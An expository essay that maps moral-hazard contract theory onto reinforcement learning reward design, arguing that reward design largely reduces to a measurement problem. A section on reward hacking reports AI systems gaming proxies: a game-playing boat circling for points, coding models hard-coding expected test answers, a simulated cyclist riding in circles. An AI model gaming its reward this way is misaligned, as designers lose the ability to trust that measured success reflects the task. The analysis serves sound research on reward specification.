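# Costless incentives and first-best contracting: does reward design reduce to a measurement problem?

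## Why incentives usually cost something

Contract theory is the branch of economics that studies how to design incentives between parties who have different information. Most of it starts with a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, whose actions bring it about. Examples include an employer and a worker, a client and a lawyer, or a company's board and its chief executive. The principal usually sees only some result of the agent's actions and has to base pay on that result. More recently, artificial intelligence researchers have applied the same model to reinforcement learning, a way of training computer systems with numerical rewards, with the designer as the principal and the system in training as the agent. How well the comparison holds depends on why incentives cost anything.

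Economists call the problem of the unseen action moral hazard. The term comes from insurance. A driver with full cover has less reason to drive carefully, and the insurer sees the accident but not the driving. Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, gives the usual order of events. The principal proposes a contract, which fixes a payment for each possible result. The agent accepts it or takes another opportunity, his outside option. If he accepts, he picks an action, which costs him money or effort. His action and luck together produce a result, and the principal pays what the contract promised for it. A flat wage gives the agent no reason to choose anything but the least costly action, so pay has to depend on results, even though they are partly due to luck.

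### The principal's problem

Write a for the agent's action, c(a) for what it costs him, and x for the output, whose probabilities depend on a. The contract attaches a wage w(x) to each possible output. The agent gets satisfaction, or utility, u(w) from a wage w, and his outside option is worth ū to him. The principal keeps whatever output remains after the wage. She chooses a contract, and the action she intends it to bring about, so as to maximise

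E[x − w(x) | a],

where E[… | a] means the average over everything luck might do when the agent takes action a. She faces these constraints:

- Incentive constraint: E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ E[u(w(x)) | a′] − c(a′) for every other action a′. Given the contract, a has to be the agent's own best choice.
- Participation constraint: E[u(w(x)) | a] − c(a) ≥ ū. The agent has to do at least as well as he would by turning the job down.
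- Limited liability, where it applies: w(x) ≥ 0 for every x. The principal cannot pay less than some floor, here zero, however badly things turn out.

In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) states the problem using the first two constraints. Dean (2017) adds the floor in *G5212*, a set of game theory lecture slides.

If the principal could dictate the action, the incentive constraint would drop out and the solution would be the first best, the action that maximizes expected output minus the pay that just compensates the agent for his effort and his outside option. The incentive cost is whatever the principal gives up beyond that compensation because she can't dictate the action.

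Incentives can be costless even when the principal cannot see the agent's action. If the agent is risk-neutral, meaning that he cares only about his average pay, and the principal can charge him any sum, she can sell him the whole output for a fixed fee and lose nothing. Delegation loses value when the agent dislikes risk, when the principal cannot charge him, or when she has to base his pay on a measure that differs from what she wants.

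### Paying the agent to bear risk

Ray (2012), in *Microeconomics 2*, analyzes a project that either succeeds or fails. Suppose, for example, that the project succeeds with probability 3/4 if the agent works and 1/4 if he shirks. Working reduces his utility by 1, and his outside option gives him a utility of 1. His utility from a wage is its square root, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the last, which makes him risk-averse.

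If the principal could watch the agent work, she would pay him a flat wage of 4, which gives him utility of √4 = 2, just enough to cover his effort and his outside option. Because she can't watch him, she has to pay more for success than for failure. Working raises the chance of success by 0.5 and costs him 1 unit of utility, so the two wages must differ by at least 2 units of utility to make him work. The cheapest such wages that he will still accept are 6.25 for success and 0.25 for failure.

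The average wage is now 4.75. The extra 0.75 is the risk premium, which leaves the agent no better off because it only compensates him for uncertainty that the principal introduced to motivate him. The premium can also change which action the principal chooses. Suppose success is worth 7, so that effort adds 3.5 to expected output. If the principal could observe the action, getting effort would cost her 3 more than hiring the agent at a flat wage of 1 and letting him shirk, so effort would be worth having. With the premium it costs 3.75 more, so she lets him shirk.

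The trade-off is easier to see in Holmström's model with the economist Paul Milgrom, where the agent gets a fixed sum plus a share α of measured output. If the noise in output has variance σ² and the agent's dislike of risk is r, bearing the risk costs him ½rα²σ². The best share is α = 1/(1 + rσ²c″), where c″ is the rate at which the marginal cost of effort rises. Noisier output or a more cautious agent lowers the best share, which reduces effort. When r is zero, the best share is one.

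### Rent for an agent who cannot pay

In an example from *Module 5*, Georgiadis's lecture notes on information economics, the agent is risk-neutral, so no risk premium arises, and he has no money of his own. Working costs him c and guarantees a success worth 1. If he doesn't work, he still succeeds with probability p. His outside option is worth zero.

Without a floor on pay, the principal pays c for success and charges the agent at least pc/(1 − p) for failure. If c = 0.2 and p = ½, she pays 0.2 for success and charges 0.2 for failure. An agent who works never fails, so he never pays the charge, but the threat of it keeps him working. The principal therefore pays only the agent's cost of effort, 0.2.

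With the floor in place, the principal can't charge the agent, so the reward for success has to provide all the motivation. An agent who shirks still gets that reward half the time by luck. To make work worthwhile, the principal has to pay c/(1 − p), or 0.4, which is 0.2 more than the agent's effort costs him. Economists call this surplus a rent. Dean illustrates why floors exist with the bank Lehman Brothers, where nobody could make the manager pay $300 billion after the bankruptcy.

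Rent is a transfer, so it doesn't reduce total surplus by itself, but the principal may give up efficient effort to avoid paying it. If the effort cost rises to 0.3, the wage for success rises to 0.6, which leaves her 0.4. If she pays nothing, she gets 0.5 on average. So she gives up effort that would have added 0.5 to output at a cost of 0.3. Carroll finds the same effect in a more general model with many levels of effort, under certain conditions on how effort affects output. Higher actions leave more surplus with the agent, so the principal settles for an action at or below the efficient one.

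### Effort that the measure misdirects

So far the contract has based pay on what the principal wants. Often this isn't possible, and pay has to depend on a performance measure that stands in for it. In Holmström's smallest example, an agent has two activities, e₁ and e₂. The principal values only e₁, but the measure is e₁ + e₂. Holmström calls e₂ manipulation.

Suppose each activity costs the agent half its square, and the principal pays him 1 for every unit of the measure. He sets both activities to 1. The principal gets 1 unit of value, but the agent's costs also total 1, and he will not take the job unless his pay covers them, so no surplus is left. If he had set e₁ to 1 and e₂ to 0, the surplus would have been ½. The loss comes entirely from the measure, because nothing in the example is random, so the agent bears no risk, and he never has to pay a fine. In this setting, Holmström advises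 paying less than the full rate on the measure.

His real-world example is Wells Fargo, an American bank that set its branch managers tight targets for selling extra products and measured them daily. Some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge, which raised the measure and earned bonuses. The accounts made the bank about $2.6 million in profit, but it paid $185 million in penalties, and thousands of employees lost or left their jobs. Georgiadis (2022), in *Contracting with Moral Hazard*, interprets the Volkswagen emissions scandal the same way. The carmaker promised executives and engineers large rewards for meeting American sales targets, and employees found it easier to mask the emissions of diesel engines than to improve the cars.

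### Reward in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning trains a computer system by trial and error. At each step the system is in some situation s, takes an action a, and receives a number, the reward R(s, a). The rule that maps situations to actions is the policy, π, which in today's systems is usually a large neural network. The sum of the rewards over one run of the task, or episode, is the return. Designers usually discount it, so that a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its face value, with γ a little below 1. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected return,

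J(π, R) = E[Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ)].

For example, a designer training a robot to leave a maze might give it a reward of −1 for every step it spends inside. The policy with the highest return is then the one that gets the robot out fastest.

The formula does not include what the designer wants. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on writing reward functions with the help of language models, represents this separately as F(π), a score for how well a policy does the task. The designer's job is to find an R such that training on R produces a policy with a high F. Measured reward, which many authors call the proxy, is the number that training computes and optimises. Designer value is what the designer wants, whether or not anyone can compute it. The two can differ over the behaviours available to the system, and this difference is the measurement gap.

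The standard illustration comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), which describes a system the company trained to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners. Most people take the aim of the game to be finishing the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course, but the researchers assumed that a high score would go with finishing. The trained boat instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players, and higher than any boat could get by completing the course normally.

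That last detail rules out too little training as the explanation, because the boat earned more measured reward by circling than by racing. DeepMind (2020) described the points as a shaping reward, meaning a reward for steps along the way to a goal, which had changed the optimal policy from finishing the race to going in circles. Researchers call behaviour reward hacking when it raises measured reward while designer value falls or fails to improve.

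The boat example is ten years old, but the same pattern appears in language models that write code. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites it alongside models that pass a program's tests by hard-coding the expected answers. In coding tasks, the gap between the proxy and the true goal is unusually easy to measure. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) scores each solution twice, once with the tests used in training and once with a better set that is never used in training. It counts a solution as a hack when the first score is above one threshold and the second is below another. Outside such tasks, a better set of tests may not exist. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), designers use proxies because people's true preferences are expensive to collect, noisy and hard to observe.

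The boat example looks like the same problem as Holmström's two activities, with racing as e₁ and circling as e₂. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) drew this parallel at length, using the boat as one of its examples. It concluded that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable", much as economists had concluded about incomplete contracts. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) has since turned the parallel into an explicit optimisation problem, with a language model as the agent.

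But the other two losses, the risk premium and the rent, are hard to find in the boat race. OpenAI did not pay for the points. Nobody had to compensate the boat for an uncertain score, since training aims at the expected return. A designer can also make the penalty for a crash as large as she likes, because the agent has no limited wealth to cap it. If both losses vanish in reinforcement learning, is misdirected effort the only one left, so that designing a good reward reduces to measuring the right thing?

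## Selling the firm: how a risk-neutral agent gets perfect incentives for free

Selling the firm to the agent for a fixed fee avoids both the risk premium and the rent if the agent is risk-neutral and can bear any loss. Harris and Raviv (1979) proved in *Optimal Incentive Contracts with Imperfect Information* that no other contract does better, even one based on observing everything the agent does.

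### The theorem and its proof

In their model, output depends on the agent's action a and on a state of the world θ, which covers everything he doesn't control, such as the weather or demand. So x = X(a, θ). A contract may base pay on all three. It could, for example, name one action, pay the agent fairly for it and ruin him for any other, which amounts to dictating the action. The theorem is that this extra detail is useless when the agent is risk-neutral:

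*For any contract w₁(x, a, θ), there is a fixed fee k such that the contract w₂(x) = x − k leaves both the principal and the agent at least as well off.*

The proof is short:

1. Choose the fee. Let a₁ be the action the agent picks under w₁, and set k = E[X(a₁, θ) − w₁]. This is the amount the principal kept, on average, under the old contract.
2. Check the principal. Under w₂ she gets x − (x − k) = k, whatever the agent does and whatever the state turns out to be. Under w₁ she got the same amount on average, but it could vary. If she is risk-neutral she doesn't care about the difference, and if she dislikes risk she prefers w₂.
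3. Check the agent. He can still choose a₁. If he does, his average pay is E[X(a₁, θ)] − k, which equals his average pay under w₁. His effort cost hasn't changed either, so he is exactly as well off as before. If he now chooses a different action, he does so because it makes him at least as well off again.

The sale also gives the agent the right incentives. Under w₂ he picks the action that maximizes E[x | a] − c(a) − k. The fee doesn't depend on what he does, so he maximizes E[x | a] − c(a), which is the total surplus, and ends up choosing the first-best action for his own benefit. The principal can then raise the fee until he is only just willing to accept:

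k* = maxₐ {E[x | a] − c(a)} − ū.

The principal would have kept exactly this much if she could have seen the action and dictated it. The sale must therefore be optimal, as Goldstein points out in *Moral Hazard*, lecture slides on corporate finance, since a principal who can't see effort can't do better than one who can. Laffont and Martimort (2001), in *The Theory of Incentives I*, call an agent who has bought the firm its residual claimant, meaning that he gets whatever is left after the fixed payments, and conclude that delegating to him is costless.

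It follows that monitoring this agent is worth nothing. Suppose someone offered the principal a perfect record of everything he did, free of charge. The theorem already covers any contract she could write using the record, so some sale does at least as well, and the sale ignores the record. Harris and Raviv show that information about the action can help only if the agent is risk-averse and the principal can't observe the state. (If she sees both the state and the output, she can work out the action for herself.)

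Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, studies only risk-averse agents and cites Harris and Raviv's work, which had circulated since 1976, as the reason. He proves that, with a risk-averse agent, the best contract based on output alone is strictly worse than the first best, and that any extra signal that is informative about the action can make both parties better off, however noisy it is. Harris and Raviv credit the same finding about noisy signals to Steven Shavell, whose *Risk Sharing and Incentives in the Principal and Agent Relationship* (1979) relates the best fee schedules to the two parties' attitudes to risk.

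### The lucky executive

Rasmusen (2005), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, gives an example in which a risk-neutral company hires a risk-neutral executive. Profit is either 0 or 400. The chance of 400 is 0.5 if the executive makes little effort and 0.9 if he makes high effort, which lowers his utility by 10. Another job would give him a utility of 5.

High effort adds 160 to average profit at a cost of 10, so it is worth having. If the company could see the agent's effort, it would pay him a flat 15 for working hard, which covers his effort and his outside option. Baik (2014), in *Further Topics in Moral Hazard*, a set of slides on Rasmusen's chapter, calculates that this leaves the company with 360 − 15 = 345.

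The company can't see his effort, so it sells him the firm for 345. In a good year he makes 400 − 345 = 55, and in a bad year he loses 345. If he works hard, he gets

0.9 × 55 − 0.1 × 345 − 10 = 5

on average, the same as in the other job. If he doesn't, he gets 0.5 × 55 − 0.5 × 345 = −145. So he accepts the contract and works hard, and the company has its 345 whatever happens.

Now suppose that the executive owns nothing, so the company can't pay him less than zero. It has to motivate him with the gap between his pay in a good year and his pay in a bad one. Working hard makes the higher wage more likely by 0.4 and costs him 10, so the gap has to be at least 10/0.4 = 25. The cheapest contract with this gap pays 0 in a bad year and 25 in a good one. His average wage is then 22.5 and his utility is 12.5, which is 7.5 more than he could get elsewhere. This rent reduces the company's profit to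 337.5. The company still prefers this to paying a flat wage of 5 and accepting low effort, which would make it 195.

The rent would also make other executives compete for the job, since it is worth 12.5 and every other job is worth 5. Rasmusen uses the example to introduce efficiency wages, which are wages above the level needed to attract workers. An employer who can't fine a worker can still threaten to take away a job that is better than the alternatives.

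### How much the agent has to be able to lose

The executive doesn't need 345 in the bank for the company to avoid the rent. Haubrich (1993) showed in *Sharing with a Risk-Neutral Agent* that when the agent chooses from a limited number of actions, the full sale is usually only one of many optimal contracts. The agent's share of output only has to be large enough to make the best action worth his while. In the usual case, where the best action has a higher effort cost and produces more, the smallest share that works is the extra effort cost divided by the extra output. For the executive that is 10/160, or one sixteenth.

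A sixteenth of 400 is 25, the same gap as before, so the company can pay him 17.5 in a good year and charge him 7.5 in a bad one. He gets 5 on average, and the company gets 345. He therefore needs savings of only 7.5, which equals the rent he collects when he has no savings. If he has less than 7.5, each dollar of savings he can put at risk reduces the rent by a dollar. Laffont and Martimort derive the same relation for any project with two outcomes and two levels of effort.

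| Contract | Pay if profit is 0 | Pay if profit is 400 | Executive's utility | Company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat wage, effort observed | 15 | 15 | 5 | 345 |
| Full sale | −345 | 55 | 5 | 345 |
| Smallest share that works | −7.5 | 17.5 | 5 | 345 |
| Pay floor at zero | 0 | 25 | 12.5 | 337.5 |
| Flat wage, low effort | 5 | 5 | 5 | 195 |

A sixteenth of the profit is enough to motivate the executive because he has only two choices. That share makes high effort barely worthwhile, and he can't choose slightly less effort instead. In *EC 2010B*, Powell's (2018) lecture notes on microeconomic theory, the agent can choose any level of effort, so a pay floor affects how hard he works as well as how much he earns.

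In Powell's model, the agent's effort e is the probability that a project succeeds, and it costs him ½ce². Success is worth p to the principal, and failure is worth nothing. She pays him a fixed amount s plus a bonus b for success. The agent maximizes s + be − ½ce², so he chooses e = b/c. The first-best effort maximizes pe − ½ce², which gives e = p/c. The principal therefore has to set the bonus equal to the full value of success, b = p, which amounts to selling him the project. Any smaller bonus reduces effort. If the agent's outside option is worth nothing, she can charge him p²/(2c) for the project and keep the entire surplus.

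If she can't charge him anything, she does best to set s to zero and offer only the bonus. An effort of e requires a bonus of ce, so she pays ce² on average, twice what the effort costs him. She maximizes pe − ce² by choosing e = p/(2c), half the first best.

Take c = 1 and p = 0.8. The first-best effort is 0.8, which produces a surplus of 0.32, and the principal gets all of it if she can sell the project. With the pay floor, she offers a bonus of 0.4 and gets an effort of 0.4. Her profit is 0.16, the agent's rent is 0.08, and the remaining 0.08 of surplus is lost. A bonus of 0.8 would still get an effort of 0.8, but it would leave her no profit. Reducing effort slightly from the first best barely lowers the surplus but cuts the agent's rent by much more, so she always prefers an effort below the first best.

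Savings help this agent less than they help the executive. By Powell's formulas, the first 0.08 of savings reduces his rent but leaves his effort at 0.4. Beyond that, effort rises with savings, reaching 0.6 when he has 0.18. He needs 0.32, the full price of the project, to reach the first best. Powell refers readers to Innes (1990) for a more general analysis of contracts with limited liability.

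### What the theorem assumes

The proof uses more assumptions than the word "risk-neutral" suggests:

- The agent is risk-neutral. Step 3 looks only at his average pay.
- He can lose any amount. His pay, x − k, is negative whenever output falls short of the fee.
- He signs before he has private information. The fee is an average over all states, and he has to accept it without knowing which state he is in.
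- Both parties agree on the probabilities, so they calculate the same averages.
- A court can verify the output, or the principal can hand the output over.
- Neither party can back out of the contract later.
- There is only one agent.

The pay floor has already shown what happens when the agent's losses are limited. The other assumptions matter too.

**Risk neutrality.** If the agent dislikes risk, step 3 fails, and the principal has to lower the fee to cover the risk premium. Powell's version of the risk-averse case has the same effort cost as before, with output equal to effort plus random noise. Suppose p and c both equal 1, and there is enough noise and risk aversion that the agent's risk premium for taking the whole output is 0.5. The full sale then produces a surplus of 0.5 before subtracting the risk premium and zero after. Giving him half the output leaves the principal with 0.25.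 In this model, it is always worth reducing the agent's share slightly below the whole, because his effort is already at its best level there, and a slight reduction lowers the surplus by less than it lowers the risk premium.

Whether a full sale is still roughly right for an agent who dislikes risk only slightly depends on the model. In Powell's model it is, because the best share approaches the whole as risk aversion goes to zero. But Haubrich shows that, with a limited number of actions and two possible outcomes, the best contract usually approaches the one that gives the agent the smallest share that still gets him to take the desired action. An executive with a tiny dislike of risk would therefore get about a sixteenth of the profit, and comparing his contract with a full sale would make his incentives look far too weak. Haubrich warns against judging real executive pay this way. Haubrich's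 result has exceptions, for example when two actions are almost equally good for the principal and a little risk aversion makes her switch from one to the other.

The principal's own attitude to risk does no harm. The sale gives her a fixed amount, which is the safest thing she could have.

Laffont and Martimort study a contractor who knows his production cost. Suppose that q units are worth 10q − ½q² to the principal, and that each unit costs the contractor 2 or 4 with equal probability. The efficient quantity is 8 if the cost is low and 6 if it is high, and the surplus is 32 or 18. If the contractor signs before he learns his cost, the principal can sell him the project for 25, the average surplus. The contractor then gains 7 if his cost is low and loses 7 if it is high. He breaks even on average, so he accepts.

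If the contractor already knows his cost, he will refuse to pay 25 when it is high. The principal can cut the price to 18 so that he always accepts, but then a low-cost contractor keeps 14. She does better with a menu of two deals, one meant for each kind of contractor. To keep a low-cost contractor from taking the deal meant for a high-cost one, she makes that deal less attractive by reducing its quantity from 6 to 4. This gives her 20 on average, still well short of 25, and the smaller quantity reduces the total surplus.

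The contractor may learn his cost after signing but before he starts work. Harris and Raviv also prove their theorem for this case, provided that his effort cost is subtracted from his pay. But the contract has to bind him. Laffont and Martimort note that if a high-cost contractor can walk away instead of losing 7, the principal has to offer terms he will accept after learning his cost, which puts her back in the worse situation.

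**Agreement about the probabilities.** Suppose that Rasmusen's executive thinks hard work gives him a 0.8 chance of success, while the company correctly puts the chance at 0.9. He would pay at most 0.8 × 400 − 15 = 305 for a firm that the company values at 345. The company can do better by keeping most of the profit and paying him about 21.7 for success and −11.7 for failure. He then expects to get 5, and the company makes about 341.7. So the sale is not the best contract here, even though both parties are risk-neutral. Harris and Raviv mention the case of differing beliefs but leave it out as more difficult.

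Selling the firm requires output that a court can verify or the agent can keep. If the output is money in a bank account, a court can check it and enforce a payment of x − k. If it is a crop, the farmer can keep it, so nobody has to measure it. But a patient's health can't be sold to a doctor, and a client may know that a lawyer did badly without being able to prove it. Laffont and Martimort use the term nonverifiability when both parties know something that a court can't observe. The principal then has to base pay on some other measure, which may reward the wrong effort, as in the example of the agent with two activities.

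Two partners who split the output of a business equally each bear the full burden of their own effort but get only half of what it produces, so both work too little. To give both the right incentives, any extra output would have to be paid out in full to each of them, and so paid twice. Goldstein describes a way around this, from a 1982 model by Holmström. Each partner gets a fixed sum if total output reaches the efficient level and nothing otherwise, and an outsider keeps whatever the partners forfeit. If everyone else works, each partner has a reason to work too, because he would lose his entire payment by slacking. But if nobody else works, he has no reason to start, so the scheme can also end with nobody working.

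### Why people rarely buy the firm

Powell calls the logic of selling the firm to its workers "simultaneously compelling, trivial, and obviously impracticable". A profit share large enough to affect one worker's effort is worth far more than most workers could pay up front, and he thinks this is one of the main reasons so many jobs have weak incentives.

Rasmusen suggests that a company may prefer to hire rich people because they can lose more. A firm can also ask for a performance bond, a sum of money that the agent forfeits if he fails to deliver. The builders of the San Francisco area's BART rail system had to post bonds for the full value of their contracts. Specialist companies usually provide such bonds for between 5 and 20 times a contractor's net worth, charging 0.6 percent of the bond per year, and contractors have to consider how much of this capacity a job will use. Bonds don't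 work for workers without savings.

Where people can't pay, the law has sometimes used other punishments. Rasmusen recounts that a nineteenth-century draft of the Indian Penal Code made it a crime for the bearers of a palanquin, a covered chair carried on poles, to abandon their passengers in remote places. The bearers were too poor to pay damages.

Managers sometimes buy the companies they run in a leveraged buyout, which Rasmusen lists as a real example of selling the store. But they borrow most of the price, so if the company fails, the lenders bear much of the loss and the managers' own liability is limited.

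Risk is a problem even for people who can afford the fee. Someone who buys the business he works for may have most of his wealth in it, and few people are indifferent to risk on that scale. Fixed-rent farming is probably the oldest version of the sale. The peasant paid the landlord a lump sum and kept everything he grew. The textbook chapter *Cost of Providing Incentives* argues that this was unlikely to be the best contract, because a bad harvest mattered much more to the peasant than to the landlord. Modern franchising is closer to a partial sale, because the store's owner pays a fee at the start and then, as Powell notes, keeps a constant fraction of the revenue.

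## Matching reinforcement learning to the theorem, assumption by assumption

Few people buy the firm they work for, because few have the money and most dislike the risk. Neither obstacle arises when a designer trains a policy with rewards, because the policy doesn't have to buy anything and the rewards cost the designer nothing. The difference is easiest to see with the designer's problem written beside the principal's.

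### The two problems side by side

In the table, Eₐ is the average over luck when the agent takes action a. As before, F(π) is a score for how well the policy π does what the designer wants, and J(π, R) is the policy's expected return.

| | Principal hiring an agent | Designer training a policy |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | A wage w(x) for each output, and the action a she wants | A reward R(s, a) for each situation and action, and the policy π she wants |
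| Maximises | Eₐ[x − w(x)] | F(π) |
| Incentive constraint | Eₐ[u(w(x))] − c(a) ≥ Eₐ′[u(w(x))] − c(a′) for every a′ | J(π, R) ≥ J(π′, R) for every π′ |
| Participation constraint | Eₐ[u(w(x))] − c(a) ≥ ū | None |
| Pay floor | w(x) ≥ 0 | None |

The principal pays the wage, so it appears in what she maximises, whereas the reward appears only in the designer's constraint. The designer also has no participation constraint, since a system in training can't take another job, and no pay floor, since a reward can be any number. The agent has no separate effort cost either. If long calculations use expensive computing time, the designer bears that cost, so it counts in F, and she can put a matching penalty in R.

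Training still costs money for computers and staff, but it costs the same whether a success earns 1 or 1,000.

These differences don't arise because reinforcement learning has many steps. *Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) studies a contract in the same kind of multi-step problem, and all the usual constraints apply. At each step the principal gets a reward r and pays the agent b, and the agent bears a cost c. The principal maximises the expected sum of r − b, and the agent maximises the expected sum of b − c. This becomes the reward designer's problem only when b is no longer a payment.

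Stańczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, do propose a counterpart to the participation constraint. They treat a language model's training as a contract, which the model "rejects" when it fails to converge on the desired output. But a worker rejects a contract because he has a better alternative, so a high enough wage would change his mind, whereas raising every reward by the same amount doesn't help a network that fails to learn.

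### Why the designer needs fewer assumptions

In the theorem, incentives are free because the fee recovers, on average, everything the principal pays out. This requires the agent to value the gamble at its average payoff and to be able to cover the losses. A reward designer pays nothing out, so she has nothing to recover and needs neither assumption.

Ray's risk-averse worker got 4.75 on average instead of 4, because he wouldn't take an uncertain wage without extra pay for the risk. Suppose a learner were also risk-averse, with utility equal to the square root of its return. The designer could give it 100 for success and 0 for failure, a utility gap of 10. A gap of 2 is enough to make it work, and the designer would lose nothing by making its reward uncertain.

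Risk aversion could still push the learner toward safe actions with a low average. The designer can correct that for free too, if she knows the learner's attitude to risk. If she wants it to maximise the average of some quantity x that is never negative, she can set its return to x², whose square root is x. (What attitudes to risk trained policies really have is a question in its own right.)

Rents disappear in the same way. In Powell's model, a principal who couldn't charge the agent chose to induce only half the efficient effort, because a bonus equal to the full value of success, 0.8, would have left her no profit. A designer can set the reward to 0.8 for success and 0 for failure. The learner then chooses an effort of 0.8, and the designer keeps the whole surplus of 0.32, even if she bears the cost of the effort.

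Designers often impose a floor and a ceiling on rewards themselves, clipping values to a range such as −1 to 1 to keep training stable. Clipping does harm when it gives different outcomes the same reward, for example when wins of 5 and 50 both count as 1. This harm is a measurement error and creates no rent for the agent.

Most of the theorem's other assumptions also don't matter in reinforcement learning. A contractor who already knew his cost could refuse a price based on the average, and one who learned it later could walk away, but a policy in training can do neither. The parties to a sale also have to agree on the odds, whereas training adjusts a policy according to the rewards it actually receives. Yılmaz and colleagues simulated small random problems in which a paid agent was wrong about what his actions would lead to. The principal promised him more in total than she would have promised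 an agent who shared her beliefs, although she ended up paying less under the true odds. A reward designer can make such larger promises at no cost.

Even the problem of the two partners gets easier, because a designer who trains two policies to work together can reward each with the team's whole output at no extra cost. The policies can still get stuck if each one's work is useless without the other's and neither starts.

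The only remaining requirement is verifiable output. The buyer of a firm needs output that a court can check or that he can keep. A policy doesn't keep its output, so the designer needs something that a computer can calculate or people can score often enough to train on.

### What replaces the fixed fee

In a sale, the fee divides the surplus between the parties without affecting the agent's choice. A designer has no surplus to divide, but she can still adjust the reward without changing the best policy. She often wants to, because some rewards are easier to learn from than others.

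The simplest such change is to multiply every reward by the same positive number. Since J(π, cR) = c·J(π, R), the ranking of policies stays the same. The robot in the maze loses 1 for every step, so a 10-step route returns −10 and a 14-step route returns −14. Multiplying the reward by 5 makes the returns −50 and −70, and the shorter route is still better.

Contracts don't allow this. If a company cut the executive's share of profit from a half to a hundredth, he would stop working hard, because his pay would shrink but his effort cost wouldn't. In reinforcement learning, the costs are usually part of R, so they shrink too. But if the designer scales only the reward for finishing and leaves a penalty for computing time unchanged, she changes the trade-off just as the company would. The same happens if she scales R but not a penalty added to the training objective outside the reward.

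Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified another safe change. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and adds an extra reward for each move from a state s to a state s′:

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

Over an episode of n steps, the extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀).

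The intermediate potentials cancel in the return. If the potential is zero wherever an episode ends, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the policy doesn't affect the starting state. The new return is therefore the old one minus a constant, just as the buyer of a firm gets x − k.

Klassen's (2016) slides on this work, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, describe a bicycle that can move forward or back along a line of four positions. Each move earns −1, except the last one into the goal, which earns 100. Riding straight there from the first position returns −3 + 100 = 97. To speed up learning, a designer might add 3 for every move toward the goal. But then a move forward and a move back earn (−1 + 3) − 1 = 1, so the rider can collect 1 per round trip forever and has no reason to arrive. This happened in practice in 1998, when Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for driving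 toward a goal without punishing it for driving away, and it rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

The repair is to give the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal 9 as well. A forward move still gains 3, but a move back now loses 3, so a round trip costs 2, as it did before the bonus. Every ride that reaches the goal from the first position returns 9 more than it used to, and the straight ride is the best again. (Subtracting 9 from every potential sets the goal's to zero, as the formula requires, without changing any of the differences.)

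The condition on final states is easy to violate. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) points out that training often cuts experience into episodes of limited length, which can stop in states with any potential. The leftover term γⁿΦ(sₙ) then differs between policies. Suppose each step in a maze gives a reward of −1, γ is 1, and there are two exits, one 3 steps away with potential 0 and one 5 steps away with potential 4. Ignoring the constant −Φ(s₀), the near exit yields −3 and the far one −5 + 4 = −1, so the longer route has the higher return. The remedy, which the paper credits to Grzes, is to set the potential of every final state to zero.

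Training seldom finds the exact best policy, so it matters that potentials shift the return of every policy by the same amount. A policy that was 2 points short of the best is still 2 points short. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other kind of extra reward can change the best policy in some environments. The course notes *Reward Shaping* call this converse partial because it rests on an assumption about how actions lead from one state to another. They trace the main result to work by Porteus in 1975.

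If the designer could set the potential of each state to the best return available from there, the best shaped return from every state would be zero, much as the highest fee the agent will accept leaves him with nothing above his outside option. A principal would choose that fee to keep the surplus, whereas a designer would choose that potential because it makes the task easy to learn: the right action has an expected immediate reward of zero, and any other action has a negative one. She doesn't know the exact values, but she can estimate them. On a grid where a move went as intended 80 percent of the time, Ng and colleagues used minus the remaining distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

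Adding the same amount to the reward at every step, the most obvious counterpart to a fixed fee, can change which policy is best. In the maze, a robot that leaves in 10 steps gets a return of −10, and one that stays inside until a time limit of 100 steps gets −100. If the designer adds 2 to every step, the returns become +10 and +100, and the best policy is to stay inside. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example. If every episode lasted exactly 100 steps, the change would add 200 to every return and leave the best policy the same. An employer makes the same mistake if she switches from a price per job to an hourly wage and lets the worker decide how long the job takes.

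Constants like this can enter a reward unnoticed. Designers often learn a reward from people's comparisons of short clips of behaviour. Knox and colleagues show that when the clips are equally long, a constant cancels out of the usual model of those comparisons, so the data can't determine it. Some imitation-learning programs also wrongly give final states a value of zero, which biases a policy toward ending early or continuing, depending on the sign of the other rewards. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of diagnostic tasks, tests for this with a three-state environment in which the learner can move back and forth between two states or go to the third and end the episode. Moving back and forth is best if every reward is +1, and leaving is best if every reward is −1. A language model that gets a single score for each complete reply doesn't have this problem, since every episode contains one reward.

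### Selling the firm to a robot

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's comparison of contracts and rewards also covers the sale of the firm. They regard ownership as a way of determining a reward function, since an owner's reward is the profit his decisions produce. On this view, the AI counterpart of selling the firm would be "endowing a robot with the true human utility function".

The comparison with selling a firm is incomplete because the seller doesn't have to write down what the output is worth in every circumstance. The buyer collects the profit directly. A robot collects no profit, so the designer has to turn everything she cares about into a number, even though the rewards cost her nothing.

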